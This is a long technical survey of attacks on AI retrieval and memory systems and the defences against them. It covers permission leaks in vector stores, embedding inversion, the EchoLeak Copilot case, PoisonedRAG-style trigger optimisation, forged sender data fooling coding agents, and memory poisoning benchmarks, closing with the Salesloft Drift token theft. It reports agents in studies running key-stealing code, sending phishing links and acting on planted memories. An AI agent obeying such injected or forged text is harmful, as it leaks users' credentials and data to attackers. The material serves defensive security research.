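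Espiritu and Cash (2026) showed in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* that such hints can expose whole records in conventional databases. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, sometimes runs a query on all rows and then removes those the user may not see. This takes slightly longer if hidden rows matched, so a user can detect these matches by timing the response. An attacker who keeps halving the range of possible values can find a US Social Security number among a billion possibilities in about 30 steps, since 2³⁰ is just over a billion.

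Espiritu and Cash also recovered words from hidden documents in two text-search systems by studying relevance scores. They didn't test vector stores, which usually rank passages by similarity instead of answering exact range queries. The timing attack may not work on them, but the manager's method needs only a count of results.

### Permissions that change after indexing

A retrieval store often copies each document's permissions when it indexes the document. Suppose the store updates these copies every midnight, and a manager removes a contractor's access to a file at 9 a.m. The contractor immediately loses access through the file system, but an agent can keep quoting the file to them for another 15 hours. A deleted document can remain in the store in the same way.

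One remedy is to check the original system's current permissions for the few passages the software is about to return. Like other filters applied after the search, this can leave the user with too few results. It works best as a second check after an earlier filter.

Han and colleagues point out that removing passages from one large index can break its links and force a complete rebuild. If the company has divided the store into partitions, the removal affects only some of them.

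### Separate partitions for each customer

A company that keeps many customers' data in one data store can give each customer a partition, so that a search never touches anyone else's data. This works only if the software checks that the caller is allowed to open the partition.

HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) describes a failure of this check in ChromaDB, a popular open-source vector store that keeps passages in collections. ChromaDB checks which customer owns a collection when a request gives the collection's name, but skips the check when the request gives its identifier instead. According to a comment in the code, no filter is necessary because the identifier is unique.

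But a unique identifier shows only which collection the caller means, while one of Hardy's capabilities would also show that the caller may use it. Any logged-in user who obtained the identifier of another customer's collection could read, change or delete that customer's data. HiddenLayer first contacted ChromaDB's developers in February 2026, had received no response by May, and published in June, when the latest version still had the flaw. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45831* (2026) describes a related flaw, in which ChromaDB checked that a user held a permission but not whose data the permission covered.

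Filters can have flaws too. Spring's *CVE-2026-22729* (2026) reports one in Spring AI, a Java library for building AI applications. The library inserted users' text into its permission filters without neutralising special characters, so a logged-in user could rewrite the filter and retrieve forbidden documents. The same mistake allows SQL injection. Spring fixed this flaw in March 2026 and a similar one in April.

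In August 2026 a researcher reported that users of tl;dv, an AI note-taking service, could read more than 180,000 meeting records from other organisations. According to Timewell, only one of the database's ten containers lacked the right protection. This was an ordinary database, but a vector store with many partitions can fail in the same way.

### Recovering text from embeddings

An attacker can often turn an embedding back into text, even though it looks like a meaningless list of numbers and some companies keep embeddings instead of text to protect privacy. In vec2text, a method from 2023, one model guesses the text from the embedding. The software then computes the embedding of the guess, and a second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct the guess. After several rounds, the method's inventors recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

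In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried this on newer commercial embedding models, using up to five rounds of correction. From embeddings made by OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general instructions, ignoring capitalization. The health prompts may have been easier to recover because many used stock phrases. All the texts were 60 to 80 characters long, much shorter than the passages in most stores, so these rates don't show how much of a real store an attacker could recover.

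The attacker also needs either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings, as *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) notes in its review of such methods. Access is easy when the model is a commercial service. Encrypting the embeddings helps, but *More Than You Expect!* (2026) describes how an attacker can still infer the categories of records by observing which records appear together in search results.

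A thief may not need any of these methods, because, as Orca Security points out, vector stores usually keep the original text next to the embeddings so that applications can use it to answer questions. The whole store therefore needs at least as much protection as the documents that went into it.

### Databases open to the internet

Many vector stores have had no protection. In April 2025 UpGuard (2025) found 1,170 Chroma databases reachable from the internet, and 406 of them returned data without a login. Most of the 406 contained little more than experiments, but one exposed personal information about people who make designs for the company Canva. Chroma doesn't require a login unless the database's owner turns that setting on.

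TrendAI later found 2,500 exposed Chroma servers between September and December 2025, according to FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed*. The number may not have doubled, since the two surveys could have used different methods.

Orca Security gives no total but found more serious contents, including medical records. One open store held a company's support tickets, in which customers had written their passwords. Orca's researchers used those passwords to log in to the customers' accounts on other services. An attacker could have done the same, spreading the damage well beyond the store.

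Turning on the login does not always protect a vector store. In May 2026 SecurityWeek reported a flaw that let attackers make ChromaDB download and run a model of their choice before it checked the login. HiddenLayer estimated that the flaw affected about 73% of the ChromaDB servers on the internet. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-26190*, Milvus, another vector store, accepted all its commands without a login on a second network port until its developers fixed this. Keeping the store on a private network would protect it against outsiders in both cases.

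### Why correct filtering would not have stopped EchoLeak

The attacker's email would have passed even a perfect filter with current permissions and a separate partition for each organisation, because the employee had received it. The internal documents would have passed too, so the model would have received the same context.

To stop the attack, the filter would also have needed to check who wrote each passage. Under the rule from Willison and Bista, a model that reads a stranger's text should have only the stranger's privileges. The email's sender had no right to read internal documents, so the rule would have let Copilot use either the email or the documents in an answer, but not both.

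Reddy and Gujral propose that Copilot sort its sources by how far it trusts them and answer from one group at a time. It would use internal sources by default and outside messages only when the user asked for them. A question about an internal project would then not have retrieved the attacker's email. If the user asked for a summary of outside mail, the model would still read the malicious instructions, but its context would contain no internal documents. Copilot would also have to leave out the earlier conversation, because previous answers could contain secrets.

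This separation would prevent some useful work, such as asking Copilot to compare a supplier's emailed quote with the internal budget. Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, so they didn't measure how often users would notice the loss. The separation could also miss outside text that an employee had pasted into an internal document.

Microsoft could instead let Copilot mix the sources but prevent its answers from contacting any outside address. That would close the channel EchoLeak used while letting Copilot compare the quote with the budget. But the email could still change what Copilot tells the employee, for instance by replacing a supplier's bank details with the attacker's.

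## How one poisoned email gets retrieved and acted on

EchoLeak depended on an email that matched many different questions. An attacker who just emails a malicious instruction is much less likely to succeed, because the search has to pick that email over thousands of others. Chang, Bao and colleagues tested this in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), using 11 public collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents on subjects such as finance and medicine. For each of 100 ordinary questions per collection, they added one document containing a malicious instruction, and a vector search never returned that document among the five best matches.

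Many earlier tests of prompt injection skipped this step. For example, the testers would put the malicious text in the user's latest email and then have the user ask about that email. Such tests measure what an agent does after reading an injection, but not how likely it is to read one.

### PoisonedRAG and its five planted texts

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) attacked chatbots that answer questions from retrieved passages, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They wanted the chatbots to give false answers, such as naming Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. For each question, they planted five texts. Part of each text matched the question so that the text would be retrieved, and the rest supported the false answer. In a collection of about 2.7 million texts, the chatbot gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time.

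Five planted texts can crowd out the correct ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that most attacks of this kind assume the attacker can plant enough texts to do this. In that paper, Chang and colleagues planted only one text per question. They also attacked agents with tools, so a successful attack could change what the system did as well as what it told the user.

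### What it takes to reach the top five

As in Zou and colleagues' attack, the malicious text has two parts: an attack fragment, which contains the instruction, and a trigger fragment, a short string of words used only to make the search return the whole text. The attacker can therefore write the instruction without worrying about the search, then look for a trigger fragment to put in front of it.

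The search ranks the combined text by its cosine similarity to the user's question:

s(x) = E(q) · E(x + a) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(x + a)‖)

Here q is the question, a is the attack fragment, x is the trigger fragment, x + a is the two fragments joined into one text, and E is the embedding model. If the search returns five passages, the malicious text is among them when

s(x) > c₅

where c₅ is the similarity of the fifth-best clean passage.

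For example, suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the question's embedding is (1, 0). The attack fragment alone has the embedding (0, 3), so its similarity to the question is 0 and the search doesn't return it. Adding a trigger fragment changes the text's embedding to (4, 3), which has a length of √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the similarity rises to 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The malicious text then gets into the top five if the fifth-best clean passage scores 0.75, but not if that passage scores 0.82.

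The attacker can't see the other documents, so they don't know c₅ and can only make s(x) as high as possible. Chang and colleagues used a standard trial-and-error method, in which a program generates many random fragments, scores them with the embedding model, and makes the next batch more like the best ones. The attacker needs a good guess at the question and ordinary paid access to the embedding model, but not to its internal workings. One fragment cost $0.21 with embedding models from OpenAI or Voyage AI, and at most $0.76 with a more expensive one from Alibaba.

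### How often the search returned the malicious text

Chang and colleagues tried the attack with eight embedding models on a collection of financial questions. The search returned the malicious text every time with seven of the models and 90% of the time with the eighth, from OpenAI. Larger and newer embedding models were no safer.

Results varied more between collections than between models. The longer version of the paper, *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), gives results for one embedding model on all 11 collections. With trigger fragments of ten tokens, the search returned the malicious text 94.1% of the time on average, but only 74.0% on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages. With three tokens, the average was 28.4%.

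Attacks succeeded less often when a collection's clean documents closely matched the question, but the collection's size made no clear difference. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best clean passage had an average similarity of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) likewise found that attacks became much weaker when the store held many correct texts close to the question. A company with twenty good documents about its expenses policy is therefore harder to attack on that subject than a company with one.

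The attacker also has to know or guess which embedding model the store uses. Chang and colleagues tested eight models. When they used fragments built with one of the other seven against OpenAI's model, the search returned the malicious text at most 30% of the time. Fragments built with OpenAI's model worked better on other models, averaging 74% across the eight.

### From a summary request to a stolen key

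To find out what an agent would do with the retrieved text, the researchers used a collection of real emails from the energy company Enron. They had a language model write ten questions that one employee might ask about past emails, such as how to correct errors in recorded deals. For each question, they added one malicious email to the collection.

They tested two arrangements. In one, a single agent could search the email, send messages, read the contact list and run Python code. In the other, a coordinating agent divided the work among several agents, including one that searched the email, one that wrote code and one that ran it. The most successful emails contained the trigger fragment, the user's question and the attack fragment. They produced these results over five repetitions:

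| What the attacker wanted | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One agent gives a false answer | 16% | 4% |
| One agent adds a phishing link to an email | 84% | 74% |
| One agent sends a phishing link to all contacts | 98% | 84% |
| One agent runs code that steals a key | 2% | 22% |
| A team of agents runs code that steals a key | 80% | 36% |

The keys were SSH keys, which let their holder log in to other computers. The paper's abstract gives the success rate for the GPT-4o team as "over 80%", but its results table gives 80%, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. The logs show that the key was a dummy and that the code sent it to an address on the same machine, so nobody lost a real credential.

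GPT-4o almost never ran the code when it worked alone, but usually ran it as part of a team. Chang and colleagues think this is because each agent in a team receives only part of the task. In a log from one successful attack, the coordinating agent passed the attacker's code to another agent and said the IT department required it. The agent that ran the code had received neither the email nor the user's question, so it had little evidence that its teammate's request came from an attacker.

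### The permission that made the theft possible

The user had asked only for a summary of some emails, which requires permission to search and read them. The theft also required permission to run code on a machine that held keys and could send data elsewhere. Without that permission, the search would still have returned the malicious email, and the summary might have been wrong, but the key would not have been stolen.

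Dividing the permissions among several agents did not help. The agent that searched the email had no tool for running code, in keeping with least privilege, but its output went to the coordinating agent, which could ask another agent to run code. Together, the agents could therefore do everything that a single agent with all their permissions could. To prevent the theft, the designers would have had to leave the code-running agent out of tasks that don't need it, or run it in a sandbox with no keys and no outside connections.

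Removing only the agent's ability to run code would not prevent the phishing attack, which needed the contact list and permission to send email. The agent doesn't need those to write a summary either.

### Defences at the retrieval step

Chang and colleagues tested three ways to keep the malicious text out of the search results:

- **Rewording the question.** The software paraphrases the user's question before searching, so that a fragment written for the original wording no longer matches. On most collections this reduced retrieval by less than 10%, because the paraphrase has nearly the same meaning and so nearly the same embedding. When the attacker prepared for several paraphrases at once, retrieval recovered.
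- **Filtering out unnatural text.** Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. The malicious documents averaged 154.1 and the clean ones 46.6, so a filter could have separated them. But when the researchers repeated the malicious text within the document, its perplexity fell to 14.4, since repetition is easy to predict.
- **Masking words.** The software hides some words of each document at random, hoping to remove the trigger fragment. Hiding ten words at random had no effect. Hiding exactly the right words did help, but a defender doesn't know which they are, and many are ordinary words such as "business".

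A check for repeated passages might catch the trick that defeated the perplexity filter, though an attacker could then try a different one. *ShieldRAG* (2026) describes a similar problem with filters that look for clusters of similar documents. If attackers use several methods, the poisoned documents don't resemble each other, and the filter misses some of them.

Another approach limits the influence of any bad text that gets through. The software answers the question from each retrieved document separately and then combines the answers, so one bad document can be outvoted. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) argues that this works only if each good document is enough to answer the question by itself. The approach would not suit a user who wants a summary drawn from ten emails.

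### Keyword search and reranking

The Chang study left out two features that many retrieval systems have. One is hybrid search, which combines the vector score with a score for matching keywords. Thornton (2026) tested it in *Semantic Chameleon* against an attack that plants two documents and works only if the search returns both. Vector search alone returned both in 19 of 50 attacks, while hybrid search never did.

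When Thornton designed the documents to score well on keywords too, hybrid search returned both of them in all 25 attempts. They also often appeared for harmless questions, which could expose the attack. Counting only attacks that stayed hidden, the success rate was between 20% and 44%, depending on how much weight the search gave to keywords. Hybrid search is therefore worth having, but it may help less against the Enron attack, because its most successful emails already contained the user's question word for word.

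The other feature is a reranker, often a language model, which reads the search results and puts the best ones first. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, ran seven attacks on product recommendations through a search, a reranker and a model that wrote the final answer. The search dropped about a fifth of the altered product descriptions because the added text made them less relevant. Attacks that used strings of optimised tokens succeeded less than 2% of the time overall. Attacks in fluent text written by a language model mostly survived.

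A reranker can follow instructions in the injected text, and in one test adding a reranker raised the attacks' average success rate by 16.5 percentage points. Yin and colleagues also trained a small model to detect these attacks, and it scored 97.3% on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms.

### Newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and a current model would probably refuse most of the instructions in the Enron emails. But a better language model doesn't stop the search from returning a malicious email, because the ranking depends on the embedding model.

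Thornton gave poisoned documents directly to several newer models, using 15 scenarios for each. The attack succeeded 46.7% of the time on GPT-5.3, 60.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% on Llama 4. These rates aren't directly comparable to the low rates for recent models in other injection tests, because they measure something different. An attack counted as a success if the answer contained usable malicious advice, such as how to turn off a security check, and the models had no tools to act on it. In a separate rating of how harmful the answers were, only one of Sonnet's 15 counted as a safety violation.

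### Forged data instead of instructions

An attacker can also imitate information that the agent has good reason to trust, such as the name of an email's sender, instead of giving the agent instructions. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe one such attack, from July, in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*.

When an agent reads email through a tool, it receives each message as labelled fields. The mail service fills in the sender, and whoever wrote the message controls the body. In the researchers' example, the attacker writes a body that looks like the end of one message and the start of another from Alice, someone the user knows. The mail tool treats this as the body of a single email, but the model reads it as two emails and attributes the second to Alice. The imitation doesn't have to be exact, because a model can interpret inexact punctuation that ordinary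 software would reject.

The researchers used the same method on GitHub. A user asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended, which is a sensible precaution against strangers' advice. The attacker posts a comment containing text that looks like a separate comment from the maintainer, recommending a command. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all ran the attacker's command after asking for the user's approval, but their explanations attributed the command to the maintainer.

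Choi and colleagues compared this attack with ordinary injection on agents running GPT-5.2. Across all the defences they tried, injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time. Forged data succeeded 49.1% of the time with no added defence. A filter trained to detect injections caught none of the 108 attacks because they contained no suspicious commands. A second model that checked whether the agent was still doing the user's task made little difference, because the agent was still doing that task, but with false information.

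Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro made the same mistake in about a third of simpler tests, in which the model only had to answer questions about the data. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the researchers' reports. All the models tested date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

This attack also affects the proposal to have Copilot keep outside emails apart from internal documents. If the model sorts the messages using the text in its context, an outsider can forge an internal sender. The separation is safe if ordinary software sorts the messages before the model reads them, using the mail service's own record of the sender.

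A simple defence is to add a random code that the attacker can't predict to each field's name. This reduced the attack success rate to 28.7%, while the agents completed 83.3% of their ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without the defence. Most of the remaining attacks added a false entry to a list, such as an extra payment in a bank statement that the agent was adding up. Only the strict version of CaMeL, a system that tracks where each piece of data came from, stopped every attack, but agents using it completed only 36.5% of their tasks.

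## MemoryDojo: poisoned text that persists in an agent's memory

An agent both reads and writes its own memory, whereas it only reads from a document store. After a session it saves notes, such as the user's preferences or how it solved a problem, and in later sessions the host puts the relevant notes back in its context. Text the agent once read in a stranger's email can therefore return as a note about what the user wants.

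*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that falsely says the user prefers to have outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the preference and forward every later invoice too, long after the email has left its context.

The saved note can also lose the record of where it came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering. The agent rewrites a web page in its own words, and the note then looks like one of the agent's own harmless memories.

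### How text gets into memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a study from June, identify four ways an agent comes to save something:

- The text it reads contains a command to remember something.
- The developer's instructions tell it to save anything relevant, and the model decides what qualifies.
- The context fills up or the session ends, and the model writes a summary to keep.
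- The agent finishes a task and turns the steps into a procedure for next time.

Only the first requires the attacker to write a command. In one of the study's examples, a document about a company's network states that re-entering passwords at a certain website is standard procedure. An agent may save this as a useful fact, and a filter that looks for commands would miss it because it contains none.

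### What MemoryDojo measured

MemoryDojo, a benchmark from November 2026, has 155 series of 3 to 60 sessions. Each session is one task, such as creating a calendar event or comparing car rentals. The memory system supplies notes before each session and saves a record afterwards. The attacker adds poisoned text to the result of one tool call, usually in the first session, and then does nothing more. The attacker's goals are mild, such as transferring $10 or recommending a particular hotel.

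The benchmark has three main measures:

insertion rate = runs with poison in memory after the poisoned session ÷ all runs

retrieval rate = later sessions in which the memory returns poison ÷ all later sessions

later action rate = later sessions in which the agent does what the attacker wanted ÷ all later sessions

A language model judges whether a note contains the poisoned text, and reworded or partial copies count. The later action rate excludes the session in which the agent first read the poisoned text, so the text can affect the rate only through memory.

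Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems with agents running GPT-5.6 Luna. These are the results for the 93 series that stayed within one kind of work, such as banking. The insertion and retrieval rates are for plain poison, and the last column is for poison that the researchers had optimised:

| Memory system | Insertion | Retrieval | Later action, plain | Later action, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
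| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

The systems differ mainly in what they keep and what they return. Mem0 extracts facts from each session, which sometimes removes the poison. Graphiti keeps the full text but returns only short facts about how people and things are related. In one banking run, it stored the poison word for word, but the facts it returned did not include the poison. Memora can return the whole record of a session alongside a fact taken from it, so retrieving even a harmless fact can also return the poison.

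A second language model repeatedly rewrote the poisoned text to make it more effective, using a description of the memory system and the results of trial runs in a separate test environment. With Letta, the rewriting helped mostly by making the agent more likely to act on the poisoned text it retrieved. That rate rose from 24% to 64%, while the retrieval rate rose only from 65% to 72%.

### Persistence and propagation

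Poisoned text persists when the memory keeps returning the note from the original session, and it propagates when the agent writes it into further notes. For example, an agent that forwards an invoice may record that it did so, and the record then makes forwarding invoices look like an established practice.

Depending on the memory system, 18 to 40% of the poisoned retrievals included at least one such copy when the poison was plain, and 37 to 63% did when it was optimised. An owner who finds and deletes the original note may therefore leave the instruction in place elsewhere.

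Memory systems were harder to poison when they held a lot of other material. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations and then mixed tasks of all four kinds, the later action rate ranged from zero for Letta to 5.3% for Memora. But with Memora, the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once in 45.2% of runs. A low rate per task can add up to a serious risk for someone who uses the agent every day.

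### From a 60–89% action rate to an end-to-end rate

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, May 2026) tested an attack it calls sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker controls only an outside document that the user gives to the assistant, such as a web page or a shared file, and can't see the assistant's memory of the user or later conversations. The document makes the assistant save a false memory about the user, which stays dormant until a later request makes it relevant.

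They report that poisoned memories led agents to take the attacker's intended action in 60 to 89% of tests, depending on the model. These tests used related tasks and assumed that the agent had already saved and retrieved the memory. An attacker has to succeed at every stage:

end-to-end rate = insertion × retrieval × action

Here the retrieval rate covers only memories that the agent saved, and the action rate covers only memories that it retrieved. The researchers measured all three for GPT-5.4, using a separate model to select relevant memories:

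- For requests related to the false memory, 0.810 × 0.901 × 0.863 = 0.63, or 63%.
- For unrelated requests, 0.790 × 0.139 × 0.273 = 0.03, or 3%.

If one in five of the user's later requests is related, the average rate per request is 0.2 × 63% + 0.8 × 3% = 15%. If only one target in ten ever gives the document to the assistant, the rate across all targets falls to 1.5%. The one-in-five and one-in-ten figures are invented for this example, and real ones would vary widely between users.

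The gap is even larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It acted on 60% of the false memories in related tasks, but its end-to-end rate was 3% because it saved only 3 of the 100 false memories in that test.

The retrieval method also matters. A vector search with no minimum score returned GPT-5.4's false memories every time, even for unrelated requests. Pulipaka and colleagues estimate that this would raise the end-to-end rate for unrelated requests from 3% to 21.6%.

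### Attackers with less and more access

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, July 2026) studies an attack named GhostWriter, in which the attacker can only send the user emails or calendar invitations. One email claims that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address, and when the user next asks it to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

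Across five memory systems and four models, the agents saved the poisoned text about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time after retrieving it. The models were small or fairly old, including GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, so stronger ones may do better. A ChatGPT model asked to look for injections caught 85% of the emails phrased as orders but only 6% of those phrased as information or polite requests.

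*MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with more access, who knows the code that rewrites memories before storage. The attacker adds three records, either by writing to the store directly or by chatting with the agent as an ordinary user. The attacker wants the agent to choose a dangerous tool that it is allowed to use, such as one that shuts down a server, when it should examine the logs first.

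The planted records resemble a technical fact, an incident report and a company policy, and none of them orders the agent to do anything. With direct access to the agent's memory, the attack succeeded up to 85.9% of the time. Planting the records through conversation lowered the rate by an average of 9.9 percentage points. In one test, using three records of the same kind lowered it from 78.6% to 59.4%, probably because different kinds of record seem to confirm each other. The attack weakened as the memory filled up, but it still succeeded 43.1% of the time after the number of ordinary records had grown from 300 to 2,000.

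### Why useful memories are easier to poison

An agent that works on a project for weeks needs to save what it learns and recall it without being asked. Dash and colleagues argue that both behaviors also help an attacker. They compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. Hermes saves more freely and loads its saved memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

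Hermes saved the poisoned text to memory in 66.7% of tests, compared with 34.3% for OpenClaw. Once saved, the text influenced a later session 64.7% of the time in Hermes and 17.4% in OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw.

The study didn't measure how much more useful Hermes's memory is, and the two agents may differ in other relevant ways. MemoryDojo offers some support for the trade-off. In its test with 50 earlier conversations, A-MEM and Memora answered the most questions about those conversations correctly and also had the highest later action rates, but five systems are too few to confirm the trade-off.

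### Source labels

Filtering memories by their content works poorly because a false preference looks much like a true one. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a filter caught 83% of ordinary indirect injections but none of 360 poisoned memories. A label recording each memory's source doesn't depend on the memory's wording.

In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) tested trust labels for agent memories on six models in a simulated office over 60 sessions, with 150 planted items per model. Software outside the model applied a "trusted" label to everything the user had stated and an "untrusted" label to anything the agent wrote after reading an outside document in the same session, so rewriting the text couldn't hide its origin. In one version, the model only saw the labels. In another, the software also enforced them by preventing an untrusted memory from determining an action until the user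 had confirmed it.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The figures are the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action. Labels alone were nearly enough for four of the models, but a designer who relied on them would have to test each new model. Enforcement worked on all six, although the planted texts were simple and Motwani did not adapt them to the defence.

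The drawback is that the agent also has to ask the user when an outsider is honest, for example before paying a supplier who really has emailed new bank details. With no attacker present, the share of requests that the agents completed correctly without involving the user fell from between 89% and 100% to 86% for every model.

Showing the labels without enforcing them often reduced the agents' usefulness more than enforcing them did. Without enforcement, the memory system merged the user's statements with outside ones and marked the result as untrusted. Cautious models then asked about things the user had already told them, and Gemini's share fell to 70%. The enforced version never merged trusted and untrusted notes.

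### Approval

A host can ask the user for approval when the agent saves a memory or when it uses one. The user would probably notice a request to save "forward all outgoing invoices to this address". But a colleague's new email address looks routine, so the user might approve it without checking.

Motwani's software prompts the user for approval only when an untrusted memory is about to determine an action, and it shows the memory's source. It made at most about 10 requests per 100 tasks. The simulated user approved one bad request in ten. When that rose to one in two, the attack success rate for Llama rose from 4.7% to 15.3%, while for four of the other models it stayed below 1%. Those four mostly asked the user for the correct detail instead of proposing the planted one. The test did not include real users, who might pay less attention than the simulated one.

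Torres and colleagues instead had language models decide which writes to approve. Their strictest policy scores each candidate memory on seven points, including its source and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. It admitted about 15% of the poisoned memories with three of the models but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a second check at retrieval brought the average rate of successful attacks below 12% for those three models and to 20% for Llama.

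They didn't test an attacker who knew about these checks, which could make a large difference. Pulipaka and colleagues used optimised instructions to stop Kimi K2.6 from saving false preferences and beliefs found in documents. This lowered the insertion rate to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the defence raised it to 64.6%.

### Expiry and separate memories

If untrusted memories expire, a false one has less time to do harm. Motwani deleted them after 20 sessions, but an attack can succeed before then, and expiry also deletes useful details. When the enforced version ran without an attacker, the agent lacked a needed detail in 1 to 7% of requests, because it had never saved the detail or the detail had expired.

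Expiry also has to cover the agent's own notes. Motwani's software had no effect on the attacks when it deleted only the exact text that tools had returned. Each new copy of a poisoned note would also restart the expiry period unless it kept the original's expiry date.

Another option is to give the agent a separate memory for each kind of work, so that poison from a travel site can't affect its banking. In MemoryDojo's mixed series, the agent's later action rate was between 10.9 and 38.1%, depending on the memory system, when it was doing the kind of work that the poison targeted. For other kinds of work, the rate was at most 6.4%. These results suggest that separation would prevent the less common attacks but leave most of the danger, because the false instruction about invoices would be in the same memory that the agent uses to handle invoices.

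### A store shared by many agents

If a company's agents share one memory so that each can use what the others have learned, an attacker needs only one of them to save the poisoned text. In Motwani's tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 saved 6% of the planted items and Llama 4 Maverick saved all of them. If the two shared a memory, Haiku's low save rate would give it little protection, because it could retrieve whatever Llama had saved.

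Sharing memory also connects the agents' permissions, as passing messages did for the team of agents in the Enron test. Suppose one agent reads public web pages and can't send anything, while another pays the company's bills and never reads text from strangers. If both use the same memory, false bank details from a web page can reach the agent that pays the bills. A policy check on the payment could still stop it.

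MemMorph's chat route is more serious in a shared store, because an ordinary user could plant records that affect everyone else. A memory's label there has to identify which user stated it, not just that a user did, and one person's approval of a false record shouldn't make it trusted for the whole company. Dash and colleagues did not study shared stores, so their rates don't show how often such attacks would succeed.

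The company could restrict agents that read outside text to writing in their own part of the memory store, and keep that part out of the context of any agent with valuable permissions. The payments agent would then miss some of what other agents had stored, including genuine changes to suppliers' details, and a person would have to check and enter those.

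## Salesloft Drift and WorkOS: harm done through access alone

A poisoned memory has no effect until an agent acts on it, but someone with a working credential can call a service directly. Neither of the two incidents in this section required anyone to deceive a model. In August 2025, attackers used credentials stored by Drift, an AI chat agent, to copy data from many companies. In October 2026, an outside researcher's AI agent retrieved customer records from WorkOS, a company that sells login software, through a tool meant only for WorkOS staff.

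### The tokens Drift stored

Companies put Drift on their websites to chat with visitors. Salesloft, which owns Drift, let these companies connect it to services such as Google Workspace email and Salesforce, a database where companies keep their sales and customer records.

When an administrator connects an application like Drift to Salesforce, Salesforce issues the application two tokens under the OAuth standard. The application sends the access token with each request. That token expires fairly soon, and the application then uses the refresh token to get a new one without asking the administrator again. Customers don't have to share their passwords, but the application's owner stores working credentials for every connected customer. A tool server that links many users to an outside service often has to do the same.

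### From a GitHub account to customers' records

Salesloft hired Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, to investigate. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user, set up automated workflows and stole secrets. They then entered Drift's systems on Amazon Web Services and took customers' OAuth tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account, and Mandiant's published summary doesn't explain it either.

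Google found that the attackers used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce instances from 8 August until at least 18 August (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, 2025). They first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in each instance, then retrieved the records. One query asked for up to 10,000 support cases. The attackers didn't need a flaw in Salesforce itself, because the tokens were valid.

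They then searched the copied data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues think finding these credentials was the main purpose of the theft. Customers sometimes write passwords in support cases, as Orca Security found in an exposed vector store. A password in a stolen case could let the attackers into a company that had never used Drift.

### How many organisations lost data

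Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that they were affected. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) refers only to "a small number" of customers. The true number probably lies between 22 and 700, because the higher figure may include organisations that lost nothing, and the lower one omits any that were still investigating or chose not to disclose that they were affected.

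The data a customer could lose depended on what it had connected to Drift. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift but had never linked it directly to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce data was safe, but that the attackers might have reached one email account through a separate connection called Drift Email. In Google Workspace, the stolen tokens worked only for the individual accounts that a customer had connected to Drift.

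### What revocation did

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, so administrators had to log in again to reconnect. The revocation made the stolen Salesforce tokens useless, but it came 12 days after the first known theft and two days after the last. It did not affect the passwords and keys in the copied records, which their owners had to find and replace.

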